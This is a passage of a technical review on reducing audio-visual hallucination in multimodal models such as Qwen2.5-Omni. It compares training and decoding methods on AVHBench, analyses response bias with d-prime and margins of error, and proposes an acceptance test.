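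When Ma and Lin applied GRPO after the repair, written answers followed the sound more often, but the index did not change. The six trials might also have improved written answers somewhat without changing the index. Their conclusion holds for the picture's influence on immediate answers but is less certain for everything else.

A gain in accuracy can hide a slight rise in invented sounds, as it did in the same GRPO run. The repaired model's accuracy on AVHBench questions about sound rose from 67.7 to 73.2 percent. Its recognition of real sounds rose from 61.7 to 75.4 percent, but its correct denials of absent ones, calculated from these figures, fell from about 74 to 71 percent.

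The models and data differ as well. Most of the gains in reasoning come from Qwen3-Omni, which is larger and newer than the Qwen2.5-Omni in Ma and Lin's trials. *Separate First, Fuse Later* made almost no difference to the older model's answers about sound. The selection of training questions may also contribute as much to the gains as the reward formulas. Lin and colleagues kept only questions that the picture alone could not answer, and Li and colleagues dropped those that the model could solve from either stream alone. Both rules remove many of the clips on which guessing is often rewarded.

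For now, the evidence better supports training on balanced swapped clips first and using reinforcement learning afterwards. Training on these clips needs no judge, and its effect persists after GRPO. Separate reasoning and a named stream are reasonable additions for models that reason before they answer. A reward from a judge without audio input is harder to justify, however much it raises accuracy on ordinary videos.

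## Checking whether the training worked and what it cost

Reported gains don't reliably show which training method works best, because research groups test the same model differently and get very different scores even before training. A better check compares the model before and after training, using the same questions, prompt and scoring. It also includes decoding methods, which need no training because they change only how a model chooses its words. In one direct comparison, preference training clearly beat the older decoding methods. Two newer decoding methods have gained about as much as preference training on yes-or-no questions, but they make every answer slower.

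### Why published gains don't give a ranking

Ma and Lin compare published results on AVHBench's questions about sound. Every method in their table builds on Qwen2.5-Omni. The first two are decoding methods, *AVCD* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2025) and *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The last column covers questions about whether sound and picture match.

| Method | Training data | Starting accuracy (%) | Change, sound (points) | Change, matching (points) |
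|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVCD | None | 73.0 | +2.8 | – |
| MAD | None | 73.0 | +5.7 | – |
| ACPO | Pairs with swapped sound | 66.7 | +2.6 | – |
| OmniDPO | Pairs with noisy streams | 67.6 | +9.9 | – |
| MoD-DPO++ | Pairs with corrupted streams | 77.4 | +6.0 | +15.0 |
| Fine-tuning by the MMA-Bench group | Swapped AudioSet clips | 71.7 | +8.2 | 0.0 |
| Ma and Lin's repair | Swapped music clips | 61.9 | +5.8 | +7.2 |
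| Repair, then GRPO | The same, then general questions | 61.9 | +11.3 | +7.3 |

The starting scores range from 61.9 to 77.4 percent. The largest gain, 11.3 points, raised the score from 61.9 to 73.2 percent, which is still lower than the untrained model's score in the MoD-DPO study. The 61.9 belongs to a version that Ma and Lin had already fine-tuned, but the other groups all used the released Qwen2.5-Omni and still got scores from 66.7 to 77.4 percent.

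Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain much of this. Ma and Lin prompt the model to describe the clip and reason before it answers, then take the first "yes" or "no" inside the answer tags. Chaubey and colleagues score by matching strings in the response. The starting model answered "yes" to about 37 percent of the questions in Ma and Lin's test, 68 percent in the MoD-DPO study and 81 percent in the OmniDPO study, so the methods had different errors to correct. With OmniDPO, the model improved mainly at denying absent sounds, whereas with Ma and Lin's repair it improved mainly at recognising real ones.

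How researchers score unusable answers can also change a result. Ma and Lin's full method followed the sound more often than the version trained to report mismatches, by 14 to 31 points depending on how they scored those answers.

Measuring each gain as a share of the starting errors makes the methods look more alike. OmniDPO removed 31 percent of the errors, the repair with GRPO 30 percent, fine-tuning on AudioSet swaps 29 percent and MoD-DPO++ 27 percent. These figures still don't rank the methods, because the errors differed. The training data also differ in how close they are to the test. AVHBench takes its clips from AudioCaps and VALOR. MoD-DPO also used training clips from both, and ACPO trained on VALOR clips. Anyone repeating the comparison should check whether the training and test sets share recordings.

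### Decoding methods as a baseline

Contrastive decoding compares the model's scores for the real clip with its scores for a distorted copy. For a copy with distorted sound, the adjusted score of a token *y* is

$$\ell^{*}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v,a) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v,a'),$$

where ℓ is the raw score that the model turns into a probability, *v* is the picture, *a* the sound, *a*′ the distorted sound and α the strength of the contrast. Suppose a police car has its siren off, and "Yes, I hear a siren" leads "No" by 0.5 with the real track and by 1.5 with noise. With α = 1, the lead becomes 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer changes to "No". If the model ignores the sound, both leads are the same and the method changes nothing. It can strengthen the sound's influence but can't create it.

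AVCD extends this to three inputs: picture, sound and text. It uses attention weights to find the dominant input, then hides the most-attended parts of the other two, separately and together. This takes up to three extra passes through the model per token, but AVCD skips them when the model is confident. Jung and colleagues report that AVCD raised AVHBench accuracy by 6 percent for VideoLLaMA2 and 11 percent for video-SALMONN, in relative terms.

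MAD first prompts the model to say whether the question needs audio, video or both. For every token, it then uses the probabilities of those three answers to weight four predictions, made with the full clip, the sound alone, the picture alone and the question alone. If "audio" has a probability of 0.8 and the other two answers 0.1 each, the full clip gets a weight of 2.5, the sound alone 2.75, the picture alone 1 and the question alone −2.25. Even if "audio" has a probability of 1, the picture alone keeps a weight of 1 and the sound alone gets 3.5, so MAD reduces the picture's influence on questions about sound but does not remove it.

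*CAD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) adds a check for conflict to MAD. The method, Conflict-Aware Decoding, measures how far the predictions from sound alone, picture alone and the full clip differ. It moves weight from the full clip to the separate streams only if the predictions differ and the answers disagree in a way that casts doubt on the full-clip answer. The check on the answers matters because combining streams can also help. On 800 CMM questions, Qwen2.5-Omni got 4.5 percent wrong with the full clip when each stream alone gave the right answer, and 8.7 percent right when each stream alone gave the wrong one.

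The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench. MAD and CAD also need one extra query per question.

| Decoding | About sound (%) | About picture (%) | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.9 | 1 |
| AVCD | 75.6 | 77.0 | Up to 4 |
| MAD | 79.4 | 84.7 | 4 |
| CAD | 83.2 | 85.9 | 4 |

Decoding results vary between studies too. Chung and colleagues found that AVCD raised VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on questions about sound by 2.6 points, but Deng and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Both groups were comparing AVCD with their own method, so neither had much reason to tune it. Chung and colleagues also chose MAD's strength setting using 100 examples from each dataset, which may make its scores slightly too high.

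In Chaubey and colleagues' direct comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 74.74 percent on AVHBench with an older contrastive method, 75.57 percent with AVCD and 80.42 percent after training with MoD-DPO++. This is good evidence that training beats AVCD, but AVCD is the weakest of the three methods in Deng and colleagues' test. On questions about sound, CAD gained 7.5 points and MoD-DPO++ gained 6.0, and their final scores were almost the same (83.2 percent for CAD and 83.4 percent for MoD-DPO++). CAD is therefore worth trying on the untrained model before training it for yes-or-no questions.

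The case for training is stronger when the model has to write descriptions, because part of CAD's conflict check needs a fixed list of short answers. CAD also sets its weights at the first token and keeps them for the rest of the response.

Training also takes less compute than decoding with four passes per token if many people use the model. Training with MoD-DPO++ took 1.8 hours on eight GPUs, or about 14 GPU-hours, not counting the work of making the preference pairs. If four passes per token tripled the compute for each answer, decoding would add that much compute after handling requests that normally take about seven GPU-hours.

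### Effects on other abilities

Chaubey and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on three general benchmarks before and after training. Daily-Omni needs both sound and picture, MVBench tests video and MMAU tests audio.

| Training | Daily-Omni (%) | MVBench (%) | MMAU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 69.6 | 64.6 |
| Plain DPO | 51.4 | 68.2 | 65.2 |
| OmniDPO | 50.1 | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 53.8 | 71.0 | 66.3 |

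MoD-DPO++ did not lower any of these averages, while plain DPO and OmniDPO slightly lowered the video score. The score on the speech part of MMAU did not improve, however (59.3 percent before and 59.2 after). Plain DPO also produced most of the gain on Daily-Omni, so the invariance and sensitivity terms contributed little to it. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved on all three benchmarks too. With Ma and Lin's repair, accuracy on IntentBench, a set of 2,689 general reasoning questions, stayed at about 61 percent.

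Multiple-choice scores can miss a loss of detail in descriptions. Baid and colleagues scored VideoLLaMA2's captions of the picture with two measures of overlap with a reference. After ACPO training, METEOR, which compares individual words, fell from 22.7 to 20.4 on original clips and from 23.2 to 20.2 on swapped ones. CIDEr, which gives more credit for distinctive phrases, barely changed. The average loss is therefore modest, but it fits their example of a packaged sandwich that became "crumpling plastic" in the trained model's caption.

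Baid and colleagues reply that the untrained model's scores were partly due to its tendency to write purely visual captions. That is a fair point about requests to describe both the sound and the picture, but someone who asks only about the picture wants a purely visual caption.

None of the methods in the study fixed the problem of brief, quiet sounds, such as a coin clinking under speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a clink lasting a fifth of a second fills only about five of the 250 vectors that represent ten seconds of sound. Training captions may also omit such sounds. Developers can measure this weakness by mixing short sounds into speech at several volumes and recording how often the model detects each one.

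### When a higher score only means more "no" answers

A model can appear to invent fewer sounds just by answering "no" more often. Suppose it correctly answers "yes" for 95 percent of the sounds that are present and "no" for 60 percent of those that are absent. Changing a random fifth of its "yes" answers to "no" would lower the first figure to 76 percent and raise the second to 68 percent. On a test where four-fifths of the questions are about absent sounds, its accuracy would rise from 67.0 to 69.6 percent.

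The two figures that expose this are the share of real sounds recognised and the share of absent sounds denied. Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a bias towards one answer, combines them into one number:

$$d' = z(\text{real sounds recognised}) + z(\text{absent sounds denied})$$

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. If a model only becomes stricter about saying "yes", one share rises, the other falls and *d*′ stays roughly the same. (This assumes that the model's evidence for real and absent sounds follows normal curves of equal width.)

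Applying this formula to published AVHBench results changes how some of the gains look:

| Model and training | Accuracy before and after (%) | *d*′ before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2, supervised fine-tuning | 74.0, 76.2 | 1.44, 1.46 |
| VideoLLaMA2, ACPO | 74.0, 79.9 | 1.44, 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniDPO in the MoD-DPO study | 77.4, 80.8 | 1.88, 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MoD-DPO++ | 77.4, 83.4 | 1.88, 2.15 |
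| Qwen2.5-Omni, repair and GRPO | 61.9, 73.2 | 0.64, 1.24 |

Each *d*′ has a margin of error of up to about 0.14, so OmniDPO's small drop may be due to chance. But neither OmniDPO nor supervised fine-tuning shows any sign of making the model better at telling real sounds from absent ones. Both models said "yes" too often at the start, so a stricter threshold was enough to raise their accuracy. A developer could get much of that gain without training by requiring a higher probability before accepting a "yes". The main results for MAD and CAD give only accuracy, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from a stricter threshold.

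Qwen2.5-Omni had the opposite bias when asked whether sound and picture matched. Before training in the MoD-DPO study, it almost always answered "no", so it correctly identified 99.6 percent of mismatched clips but only 9.8 percent of matching ones. After training with MoD-DPO++, it correctly identified 96.0 percent of mismatched clips and 43.3 percent of matching ones. This is a large gain, but the model still rejected more than half of the matching clips.

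### An acceptance test

The test should cover the starting model, the starting model with the best available decoding method, and the trained model, all with the same prompt and scoring. It makes sense to set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, as Ma and Lin did. They required, for example, that the model keep at least 80 percent of the repair's gain after GRPO. The steps go from simple recognition to harder uses, so that a failure is easier to explain:

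1. Start with ordinary clips, and ask about equal numbers of real and absent sounds, including brief and quiet ones. The trained model should recognise real sounds about as often as before. If it can't, its errors on conflict clips may have nothing to do with the picture.
2. Ask about the sound of swapped and muted clips. Report separately how often answers follow the sound, follow the picture or are unusable.
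3. Ask about the picture of the same clips. This catches a model that has simply learned to prefer sound.
4. Ask questions that need both streams, such as "Is the dog on the left barking?" Accuracy should fall when either stream is missing. Include questions about matching, and report matching and mismatched clips separately.
5. Ask for free descriptions of the sound, the picture and both. Count the real sounds that the model mentions and the sounds that it invents, using references from people who listened without the picture.
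6. Finish with unedited clips that contain natural conflicts, such as dubbed speech, sounds from off screen and visible objects that make no noise. Also count how often the model wrongly calls these clips edited or mismatched.

Free descriptions should be tested separately because a model that improves on short answers may not improve on them. After fine-tuning on swapped clips in the MMA-Bench study, Qwen2.5-Omni named the sound in such clips far more accurately, but its score for free descriptions of sound stayed at about 32 percent.

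### How many clips the test needs

For a score near 50 percent on 510 independent items, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{510}} = 0.043,$$

or 4.3 points in either direction. Ma and Lin's final test had 510 conflict items, but they came from only 128 questions, with about four items each. Items that share a question tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than independent ones. With *m* items per question and a correlation of ρ between them, the margin grows by a factor of

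$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With four items and a correlation of 0.3, the margin is 6.0 points. If all four items always had the same result, the margin would be 8.7 points, the same as for 128 independent items.

Ma and Lin allowed for this by drawing whole questions at random 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. Their repair raised the audio-following rate by 13.7 points, with an interval from 7.4 to 19.7. The same caution applies to AVHBench because its 5,302 questions share about 2,100 videos. Margins of error that treat the questions as independent, including those given here for *d*′, are probably somewhat too small.

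A score from 100 dubbed clips has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it can reveal a serious failure but not a small improvement. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 independent clips, but adding clips doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In four runs of Ma and Lin's repair that differed only in their random seed, the Shortcut Index fell by 0.30 to 0.36.

### How far swapped clips stand in for natural conflicts

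Swapping replaces the whole soundtrack, whereas natural conflicts are usually partial. When a dog barks off screen, the other sounds may all fit the picture. In a dubbed film, the words don't match the lip movements, but the speech starts and stops at about the right time and the background noise fits the scene. A model might handle swapped clips by detecting that none of the sound fits the picture, and then fail on clips where most of it fits.

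The MMA-Bench fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the sound to 80 percent for swapped clips with a single clear sound. When several sounds were laid over one video, accuracy rose from 3 percent to just 20 percent. Real recordings often contain several sounds at once, so the lower figure may be the better guide to accuracy on them.

Ma and Lin's results are similar. Their repair greatly reduced the picture's influence on the model's answers about swapped music clips, but the model became no better at denying that silent objects made a sound on AVHBench. AVHBench differs from the music test in two ways, and this comparison can't separate their effects. Its questions cover everyday objects instead of instruments, and only some of its clips are unedited.

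It is still unclear how well a model's results on swapped clips predict its results on natural conflicts, because the training studies described here do not compare the two. A first test would need no new data. About half of AVHBench's clips are unedited, and some of these show objects that make no sound. The published comparisons combine the unedited and swapped clips, but researchers could score the two groups separately.

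A stronger test would match each natural conflict with a swapped clip that has the same question and a similar sound, then measure the model's performance on both before and after training. If performance improved by similar amounts on both, developers could rely on swapped clips for routine testing. If it improved only on the swapped clips, they would need to add natural conflicts to the training set.
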